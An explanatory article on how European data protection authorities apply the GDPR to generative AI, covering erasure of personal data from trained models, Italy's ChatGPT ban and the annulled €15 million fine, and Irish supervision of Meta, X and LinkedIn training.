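# European Privacy Regulators, Generative AI and the Erasure of Personal Data from Trained Models

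## Data protection law and how language models are trained

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main law in Europe on the use of information about living people. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and an independent data protection authority in each member state enforces it. Since 2023 these authorities have also applied it to generative AI, products that write text or make pictures using a model built from very large amounts of data, much of it from the public web. The Italian authority's temporary ban on the chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known case.

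The GDPR gives people a right to have data about them erased or corrected. This is routine in a database, but training a language model produces billions of numbers, called weights, none of which corresponds to a particular person. In *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides for a webinar of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, Meiko Jensen concluded that it is not yet clear whether or how anyone can remove personal data from a model without retraining it from scratch.

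### Personal data and the grounds for using it

Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, identification numbers, locations and sets of details that identify someone indirectly. Information can also become personal data through its context. Jensen gives the example of the number 3, from which a reader learns nothing about anyone until it appears in the sentence "The number of children I have is: 3". A search for names will therefore miss much of the personal data in a collection of text. The definition also covers information that is already public.

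Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, using, disclosing and erasing it. Copying web pages that contain personal data into a training set is processing, and so is training a model on them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how the processing happens, and it is responsible for compliance. For a chatbot, this will usually be the company that develops and offers it, though a business that builds its own service on someone else's model can also be a controller. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the Union, free or paid, or monitors their behaviour there.

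A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and the two that matter most for training language models are consent and legitimate interest. Consent has to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. It is hardly workable for a developer that copies billions of pages, because the developer has no contact with most of the people who appear in them. Legitimate interest requires no permission in advance. It allows processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override it.

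The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree common positions, set out how to apply this basis to AI in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) describes a test in three steps:

1. **Interest.** The controller identifies an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at present, not speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can be one.
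2. **Necessity.** The processing must serve that interest, and no less intrusive way of pursuing it may exist. The amount of personal data counts here.
3. **Balancing.** The controller weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include the privacy settings of the source website and whether people know that their data are online at all.

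If a controller fails the third step, the balancing test, it can add safeguards beyond those the law requires and repeat the test. The outcome depends on the facts of each case, which is one reason the use of legitimate interest for training is still disputed. To settle the question, the Council, which represents EU governments, agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would write legitimate interest for AI development into the GDPR (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The balancing test and the right to object would remain. The change is not law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

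The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual life, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Web text contains a lot of this data. The EDPB cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that, when a dataset that mixes sensitive and other data is collected in one go, the prohibition covers all of it if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a page being open to anyone does not prove that the person it describes meant to publish it.

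### Rights, powers and fines

Four rights matter for what follows:

- **Access (Article 15):** a person can ask whether a controller is processing data about them, and obtain a copy.
- **Rectification (Article 16):** a person can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- **Erasure (Article 17):** a person can have data deleted on certain grounds, for instance because the controller processed them unlawfully or no longer needs them.
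- **Objection (Article 21):** a person can object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest, and the controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue.

A successful objection to processing is itself a ground for erasure, so a developer that trains on the basis of legitimate interest has to expect both kinds of request. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information and for legal claims. A controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend that by two more months for complex or numerous requests.

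Article 5(2) adds a duty of accountability that will be important for trained models. A controller must comply with the law's basic principles and be able to demonstrate that it does, so a company that claims to have handled someone's data properly has the burden of showing it.

Article 58 gives every authority the same core powers. To investigate, an authority can demand information, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and computing equipment. It can warn or reprimand a controller, or order the controller to grant a person's request or to make its processing comply with the law, specifying how and by when. It can also temporarily or permanently ban processing and order the erasure of personal data. It can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them.

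Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. Breaching the basic principles, the legal bases or people's rights, or defying an authority's order, can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. The ceiling for breaches of organisational duties, such as security and record-keeping, is half as high, at €10 million or 2%.

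### The one-stop shop

Most chatbots operate in every EU country, so a company could face a separate investigation in each. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the company instead deals mainly with one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main EU establishment. This is normally where its central administration in the Union is.

Suppose a chatbot company has its European head office in Dublin. A woman in Vienna finds that the chatbot gives out private details about her, and complains to the Austrian authority. If the problem affects users across Europe, the Irish authority leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the Austrian authority and the others concerned, who have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the Austrian authority objects and the Irish authority accepts the objection, the Irish authority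 circulates a revised draft, with two weeks for further objections. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one or two months. If the EDPB can't reach that majority in time, a simple majority is enough. The Irish authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's.

The procedure prevents companies from receiving contradictory orders, but it concentrates much work and influence in the countries where large technology firms have their European offices. The GDPR requires the lead authority to submit its draft decision "without delay" but sets no deadline.

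National regulators can act faster in two situations. First, under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Second, the one-stop shop covers only companies with an establishment in the Union. Any other company has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against it directly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no such establishment at the time of the Italian ban.

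The EDPB also gives opinions on questions of general importance. It issued its 2024 opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish authority, which had pointed out that the national regulators had no common position.

### How developers train a language model

The EDPB divides a model's life into a development phase, which covers everything up to release, and a deployment phase, which covers its use. Developers begin by gathering text from books, licensed archives and above all the web, where automated programs copy public pages in bulk (web scraping). News sites, forums, social media and personal homepages all contain personal data. Developers then filter the text, remove duplicates and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

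The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A formula compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

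Suppose the training text contains the invented sentence "Anna Keller lives in Graz", and the network gives "Graz" a probability of 1% after "Anna Keller lives in". The loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 4.6. At a probability of 50% it would be about 0.7. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights at once. In practice it averages this calculation over a batch of passages, so the update depends on unrelated text as well as the sentence about Anna Keller. The next batch changes the same weights again.

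After this first stage, the model continues text fluently but is not yet a useful assistant. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further using smaller, more selective material, such as example answers written by people or ratings of the model's own replies. This material can also contain personal data, especially if it includes conversations with users. Once the model is deployed, the weights normally stay fixed. Given a user's question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one token after another to form a reply. The model is part of a larger system that includes a user interface and often web search and an output filter. The filter blocks or alters replies without changing the weights.

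The finished network contains no entry for Anna Keller. Jensen describes training as a compression of information, which can be severe. A model with ten billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens of text has only one weight for every thousand tokens. Each weight helps process text on many subjects. According to the EDPB, models usually contain parameters that represent probabilistic relationships in the data, rather than records that one could isolate directly. Personal data may still be recoverable from the weights, and whether the weights themselves then count as personal data is a separate legal question.

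### Deleting a row and removing a sentence

A customer database stores the details of a customer, Anna Keller, in a numbered row. To erase them, the company looks up the number, deletes the row and searches again to confirm that it is gone. Backups and other copies also need attention, but each copy has a location, and the other customers' rows remain unchanged.

A developer can do much the same with the stored training text. That leaves the weights unchanged, and a little notation shows why they are harder to deal with. Write w₀ for the starting weights, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the adjustments that successive batches call for. Each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment:

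w₁ = w₀ − η·g₁(w₀), then w₂ = w₁ − η·g₂(w₁), and so on,

where η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Suppose Anna Keller's sentence was in batch 500. Even a developer who had kept a record of that step could not simply reverse it at the end, because the program calculated step 501 from weights that already contained step 500, and every later step inherited the difference. To find out what the weights would have been without the sentence, the developer would have to go back to step 500 and repeat all the training since. The same fact may also stand on twenty other pages, in which case removing one sentence does little to remove the fact.

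Even finding out what a model holds about someone is difficult. Jensen mentioned two ways to answer a request for access. One is to ask the model, but its replies are not always complete or accurate. The other is to inspect its weights, which is a research field of its own. To erase someone's data, a developer could retrain the model from scratch without it, but Jensen considered this unlikely to happen with large language models. The alternative is to train the existing model further to remove the information. This has sometimes proved ineffective, and the changed model must also reach everyone who already has a copy.

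### Why privacy authorities acted first

The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, whatever the technology. When chatbots became widely used, data protection authorities could already investigate companies, ban processing and impose fines. The EU had no comparable law for AI models at the time. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under that schedule, the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots, apply before they can be enforced.

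| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR applies |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for two groups of high-risk AI systems apply |

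The last row reflects a change made by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, but did not change the date for general-purpose models. A note by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

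The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against model providers only since August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The GDPR allows fines of up to 4%. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Italy had banned ChatGPT more than three years earlier.

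The AI Act leaves the 2016 GDPR intact, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data, one of which allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties gives individuals a right to have their data removed, so a person who wants a model's developer to erase or correct something about them still has to rely on the GDPR.

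## Bans and fines by national authorities

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, has been the most active in Europe against generative AI. Between February 2023 and July 2026 it blocked at least four services (Replika, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Clothoff) and fined the companies behind Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI. A court has since annulled the largest fine, €15 million against OpenAI, because it found that the authority no longer had the power to decide the case.

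### The ChatGPT ban of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and began selling subscriptions two months later. On 20 March 2023 a software fault allowed some users to see the titles of other users' conversations. The Italian authority opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the fault, according to its later decision on the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March the authority's president imposed an immediate temporary limitation on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to Chiara (2025). The authority did not have to wait for a lead authority because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU.

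The limitation was in practice a ban, because a chatbot can't answer people in Italy without processing what they type. OpenAI closed the service to Italian users.

OpenAI's management met the authority on 5 April, within a week of the ban, then wrote on 6 and 7 April to offer cooperation and ask it to lift the ban. In the order that followed, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority agreed to reconsider in return for concrete measures to protect ChatGPT's users and the people whose data OpenAI had used for training. The investigation continued. The authority announced in a press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had until 30 April to comply. It also ordered an information campaign in the Italian mass media by 15 May.

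Within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of the use of their data for training, and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 28 April, the date of the authority's announcement according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The opt-out applied to future use of data, and none of the changes altered the weights of the model already in use.

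### The fine of November 2024

The authority sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. The authority adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December, announcing the €15 million fine and a compulsory six-month information campaign in a press release, Garante Privacy (2024). It had found five breaches:

| GDPR provisions | Finding against OpenAI |
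|---|---|
| Article 33 | It did not notify the Italian authority of the data breach of 20 March 2023 |
| Articles 5(2) and 6 | It did not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started |
| Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Its privacy policy did not inform people adequately |
| Articles 24 and 25(1) | It had no system for verifying users' ages |
| Article 83(5)(e) | It did not carry out the information campaign ordered in April 2023 |

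The finding on training is narrower than the news coverage suggested. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the authority as saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The formal charge combined the rule on legal bases with the duty of accountability in Article 5(2), which a company breaches if it starts training before it has chosen a legal basis, even if a valid one was available. The finding therefore did not settle whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data from the web.

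The campaign was to run on radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and, once the authority had approved it, 45 days to begin. The authority had never used this power before, which comes from Italy's data protection code and not from the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate, since it was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, was fined for what critics described as mass biometric surveillance. But the Forum found the underlying breaches hard to dispute.

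### The Court of Rome's judgment

OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine, on ten grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Filing the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI obtain a guarantee for the full €15 million from a major bank or insurer. On 18 March 2026 a single judge annulled the entire decision on the first ground, that the Italian authority was not competent to adopt it.

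The judgment depends on a few dates. OpenAI incorporated a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority told the company that it recognised this subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. The Italian authority had opened its case by then, but it did not adopt a decision for another eight and a half months.

The GDPR's one-stop-shop provisions have no explicit rule for a company that acquires an establishment while a case is under way. The court therefore relied on a July 2019 EDPB opinion requested by the French and Swedish authorities. It called the opinion soft law, which does not bind a court but is an authoritative guide to interpretation.

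According to that opinion, a company that creates its main or only EU establishment during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop shop, and any pending proceeding passes to the authority of the country where that establishment is located. This can happen until an authority adopts a final decision. The EDPB chose that cutoff because it is easy to identify and reduces the risk that two authorities, or none, consider themselves responsible.

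Applying this rule, the court found that the Italian authority had lawfully opened its procedure against OpenAI in January 2024. After the Irish recognition in February, it should have passed the file to the Irish regulator at once and continued only as one of the other authorities concerned. By November it had no power to impose a fine.

The Italian authority had prepared for this objection. It had separated infringements that were over by 15 February 2024 from those still continuing, sent the material on the continuing ones to Ireland and punished only the completed ones. The failure to report the data breach, for example, was a completed infringement once the 72 hours that the GDPR allows for a report had passed. The authority found support in a paragraph of the EDPB opinion, according to which the questions at issue "mainly" concern continuing infringements.

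The court drew the opposite conclusion from the same word, reasoning that an opinion that mainly concerns continuing infringements also concerns others. It thought the EDPB mentioned continuing infringements because a company is more likely to acquire an establishment during a long infringement than a short one. The court also objected that a judge would have to examine the merits to find out whether an infringement was over, before knowing whether the authority had been competent to rule on them. Cases with several infringements could also end up divided between countries, as this one had.

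Both parties relied on the principle that an act is subject to the law in force at the time. OpenAI applied it to the date of the decision, while the authority applied it to the dates of the infringements. The court considered the authority's argument irrelevant because the GDPR had applied throughout. The facts, however, had changed, and the EDPB opinion addressed that change.

The court then checked the exceptions to the one-stop shop, which let a national authority keep a case that affects people only in its own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act if the lead authority declines to. It found that none applied. As further confirmation, it noted that other national authorities had sent their own OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024.

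The court did not consider the other nine grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether the privacy policy was adequate or whether the fine was too high. It also did not overturn the ban of March 2023, which was not part of the appeal. It ordered each side to pay its own costs, partly because the legal questions were new.

The annulment may not be final. The full reasoning became public on 28 May 2026, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) later noted that the authority might still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court.

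### Who can still decide the case

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take over. Its *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) describes a case file that has changed hands and allegations that "remain intact". Theodore Christakis, a professor of law at Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, disagree. They argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court explained how Italy lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained any over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. Because a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, perhaps no authority can punish conduct that predates it.

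The unreported data breach shows the difficulty. The 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach of 20 March 2023 passed on 23 March, the day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary and almost eleven months before the Irish authority recognised it. If Christakis and Monga are right, the judgment means that the only authority to have ruled on this allegation no longer has jurisdiction over it, and no other authority has gained jurisdiction.

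Christakis and Monga also describe what could happen with DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company. It has no establishment in the EU, and about a dozen authorities are investigating it separately. Suppose it opened an office in one member state and obtained recognition a month before one of these authorities was ready to impose a fine. On the Court of Rome's reasoning, every pending case would have to move to the new lead authority, which might have no power over earlier conduct in other countries. Christakis and Monga consider the law on this point unsettled and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide it.

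No Irish decision has tested their prediction yet. The court's reading has the advantage of a clear cut-off date, and the EDPB opinion does refer to "any" pending proceeding. But the opinion is only guidance, and the national authorities have described the rule more narrowly in the report of their joint taskforce on ChatGPT.

### The taskforce and the other national investigations

In spring 2023 the Spanish authority and those of several German states joined Italy's in investigating ChatGPT. The French authority received at least five complaints about it. In Poland the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had produced false details about his life. OpenAI had no lead authority, so the one-stop shop offered no procedure for coordinating these cases. The EDPB created a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate them.

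The taskforce's May 2024 report offered only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still in progress. By then OpenAI had its recognised establishment in Ireland. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the taskforce stated in a footnote that, as a result, pending proceedings on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority. The Italian authority made a similar distinction six months later, but the Court of Rome rejected it.

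As of March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on the period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Soon after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority said on a call that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon, but it never did. OpenAI's move to Ireland probably explains much of this. The Court of Rome found that several authorities, which it did not name, had transferred their files there, and Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the Irish establishment may have absorbed or frozen some cases. It is less clear why the other authorities did not finish their investigations in the ten months before February 2024, when every national authority could still act on its own.

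### Replika

The Italian authority took its first measure against a generative AI service on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT ban. Its president provisionally stopped Luka, the American company that runs Replika, from processing the data of people in Italy. Replika is a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. It had no effective age check, and its replies were sometimes unsuitable for children. The privacy policy also did not specify which legal basis applied to which use of data. Luka relied on its contract with users, which the authority ruled out as a basis for processing children's data.

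Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the authority suspended its order on six conditions, which it lists in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision:

- an updated privacy policy, shown to users before they register;
- an age gate on every registration page;
- a "cooling-off period" to prevent a rejected minor from simply entering another date of birth;
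- an easy way to object to processing and to request access, correction or erasure;
- a plan for keeping people under 18 off the service;
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

By mid-July Luka reported that it had met all six, with a cooling-off period of 24 hours.

The investigation also covered how Luka developed its language model. The company said it refined the model using people's reactions to replies, their satisfaction ratings and short excerpts from their chats, after removing names, addresses and other identifiers. It denied collecting special category data. Luka argued that users who mentioned their health or sexual life did so spontaneously and had thereby given explicit consent.

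In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the challenge is pending, according to a note on the authority's website. The question of competence could arise here too, because Luka told the authority in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. The Italian authority nevertheless decided the case itself. If a court accepts Luka's claim and follows the reasoning in the OpenAI judgment, it could annul this fine as well.

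### DeepSeek, Clothoff and Character.AI

The Italian authority blocked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, which described the ban as still in force in March 2026, the company has effectively lost access to the Italian market because it did not engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI's ban lasted four weeks because the company negotiated and accepted conditions.

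In October 2025 the authority imposed a similar provisional limitation on the company behind Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of real people. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, an article on the authority's annual report, lists the limitation among several measures against deepfakes, including a warning to users of such services that they might be breaking the law.

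On 9 July 2026 the authority announced a much smaller fine, of €158,000, against Character Technologies, the American operator of Character.AI. Users of the service, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, the authority found gaps in the information given to users and weaknesses in the protection of minors and the age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks of its data processing and in appointing a representative in the EU. The GDPR requires many companies without an EU establishment to appoint one as a local contact. A representative does not count as an establishment, so appointing one does not bring a company under the one-stop shop.

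### Whether the ChatGPT fine was the only one

PPC Land called the OpenAI fine "the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch". Cross-Border Data Forum called it the only final enforcement action covering the period when generative AI reached the public, from November 2022 to March 2023.

The Replika fine does not contradict the version of the claim about a launch, because Replika had been on the market for years when the Italian authority intervened. The fine is harder to reconcile with the version about a period, because the authority issued its first order against Replika in February 2023, within that period. The claim is wrong if applied to generative AI in general, because the authority has fined at least three companies and the Court of Rome annulled only the fine against OpenAI.

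### Has enforcement failed?

Critics point mainly to the lack of final decisions. ChatGPT was the most prominent product of its kind, and authorities in at least five countries examined its launch. They issued one decision, almost two years after the launch, and a court annulled it without considering the merits, so it set no precedent for developers or other authorities. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasts this record with the amount of guidance authorities have published on web scraping and model training.

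In the same month as the OpenAI judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon for its advertising practices. The court largely upheld the findings against the company but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. PPC Land reports that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled in court or is under challenge. That figure includes fines that courts may yet confirm, so it overstates how often regulators lose.

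PPC Land also suggests that, after the judgment, other companies could copy OpenAI by launching without an EU office and then opening one before any authority reaches a final decision. The ruling does make this possible, but that does not mean OpenAI planned it. The company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, when no authority had yet acted against ChatGPT.

Despite the criticism, provisional measures changed products quickly. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month and Luka changed Replika within six months. In both cases the authority had set conditions for lifting its order, so the order probably caused the changes. DeepSeek's exclusion from Italy was another effect, and the Irish authority obtained changes from Meta and X without imposing a fine. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the companies would have done none of this voluntarily, including setting up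 in Europe. That is too strong for OpenAI, whose Irish subsidiary predates the ban, although pressure from regulators may have encouraged the company to seek recognition for it.

The Italian record supports a limited version of the criticism. Temporary bans worked when a company wanted to stay in the market and could meet the conditions by changing its notices, settings or registration process. Final decisions have achieved much less. The ChatGPT case lasted three years without a court ruling on whether the training was lawful, and the authority did not order OpenAI in that case to remove anyone's data from a trained model.

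## Supervision without fines, and whether privacy regulators oversee AI

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X. It has influenced their AI products mostly by reviewing plans before launch and recommending changes. It has also taken X to court and opened three formal inquiries into generative AI, but it does not appear to have decided any of them.

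The Data Protection Commission (DPC) calls its reviews supervision and runs them separately from inquiries and complaints. According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on five years of this work, participation is voluntary and the aim is to influence a product's design before the company starts processing personal data. The company describes the planned product and submits documents such as a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing and which sets out the risks to people. The DPC then asks questions and sends recommendations. A company can decline to follow the recommendations, but it then risks an inquiry or an urgent application to the High Court.

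### Meta's training pause

In 2024 Meta planned to train its language model on posts that adults in the EU had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June at the DPC's request. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, the DPC requested the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and Meta revised its documents and safeguards. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start the training on 27 May.

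The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* and the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) list what Meta changed:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time before training began.
- It made the objection form easier to use, kept it open for over a year, and ensured that it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
- It explained how users could switch all their past posts from public to private, which keeps them out of training.
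- It added de-identification, filtering of the training data and output filters.
- It updated its assessments of risk, of its legitimate interest, and of whether training was compatible with the purpose for which it had first collected the posts.

When Meta resumed, it still used adults' public posts and relied on legitimate interest, so users had to object if they wanted to stay out. The DPC's main achievement was to make objecting easier and to give people time to do it. Cross-Border Data Forum overstated the change when it wrote that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal.

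The time mattered because a late objection may achieve little. Island.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, a notice on the Icelandic government's website, advised users to object before the end of May, warning that their content could otherwise become part of the training data and be impossible to remove. The Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had also warned Meta's users in April, according to Euronews (2025).

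The DPC also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards work. It first expected the report in October 2025, but later made it due once Meta had completed a training run with European data. The DPC stressed that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the posts, so it can still act against Meta.

### The Cologne judgment

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sought an interim injunction to stop the training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court examined the case only provisionally.

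The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. It considered training an AI model a legitimate purpose and saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise reliably and completely.

In the balancing test, the court gave weight to the fact that Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and that the data would not contain unique identifiers such as individual users' names, email addresses or postal addresses. It also gave weight to the fact that Meta had informed users, who could keep their posts from being used by objecting or making them private. The court acknowledged that the posts could include sensitive data and information about minors and other third parties, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed.

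The consumer organisation had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms may combine personal data from different services. The court found no breach, because Meta would not link a particular person's Facebook data with their Instagram data.

The court's reasoning is strongest for people who use Facebook or Instagram. Someone without an account who appears in a friend's public post receives no notification and cannot make the post private. Removing the account holder's name from the data also may not remove a name they typed in the post. Since the judgment was provisional, neither the DPC nor another court has to follow it.

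### The High Court case against X

In August 2024 the DPC took stronger action against X, which was using its users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the DPC seek an urgent court order restricting or stopping the use of data, a power it had never used before, according to CPO Magazine. On 6 August it asked the High Court to bar X from using personal data to develop any of its AI systems. X called the requested order "draconian" and argued that it would prevent the company from carrying out essential functions, Brussels Signal reported in *X slams ‘draconian’ Irish demand to cease Grok AI data processing* (2024).

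The court never had to rule on the request, because X gave an undertaking and the DPC ended the case in September. The undertaking was narrower than the permanent suspension of processing that Cross-Border Data Forum describes. According to The Star's *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025), it covered data that X had collected from EU users before they could opt out. X could continue to train on later posts. As reported, the undertaking also concerned only further training, which leaves open what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from the earlier posts.

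### The formal inquiries

An inquiry can end in a binding order or a fine. The DPC has opened three into generative AI:

| Opened | Company | Subject | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google | Whether Google had to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop its language model PaLM 2 | Not among the inquiries that concluded or reached a key stage in 2025 |
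| April 2025 | X | Training Grok on public posts | Gathering information at the end of 2025 |
| February 2026 | X | Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Opened on 16 February 2026 |

The April 2025 inquiry could have the widest effect. When it opened the case, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that it would examine whether the training was lawful and transparent. It is also examining purpose limitation, the rule that a controller may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. X has answered several rounds of questions. A final decision could settle whether a company in Ireland may train on public posts on the basis of legitimate interest, which neither the Italian case nor the provisional Cologne judgment settled.

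The Google inquiry is about a duty to assess risks, so a finding against the company would not necessarily mean that it had trained its model unlawfully.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened the latest inquiry after people used Grok to make sexualised images of identifiable people, including children. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026), the inquiry covers the GDPR's basic principles, the legal basis, data protection by design and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. The European Commission is investigating the same image feature under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

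### LinkedIn and ChatGPT Agent

While these inquiries continued, the DPC's supervision led to changes in other products within months. In March 2025 LinkedIn told the DPC that it wanted to start training its own generative models on its European members' data in November. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive data and users under 18. LinkedIn then reduced the types of data it would use and the period they would cover. It also improved its measures for excluding minors and added filters for pages and groups where people might reveal sensitive information, such as trade union membership. Members can object through a switch in their account settings, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

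Unlike better notices, the cuts to the data reduce what enters the model even for members who never read a notification. As with Meta, the DPC did not approve the training. It considered further intervention unnecessary for now and required a report within five months of the start of training.

OpenAI approached the DPC in February 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out multi-step tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. The DPC read OpenAI's impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system's back end to see the safeguards the company had described. OpenAI then made modest changes, revising its help page and telling users more clearly to watch what the agent does, because they are giving it considerable authority to act for them. It launched the feature in the EU in July.

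### AI agents and private messages

Grok Bot, X's AI agent, collects data from a user's other accounts. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training its models on information the agent had gathered about people other than the user. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on reporting by POLITICO. X had already trained on such data, and EconoTimes mentions no request to remove the data's influence from the resulting models.

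On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several companies, not only X, had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. All of them have now committed not to, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), which does not name them.

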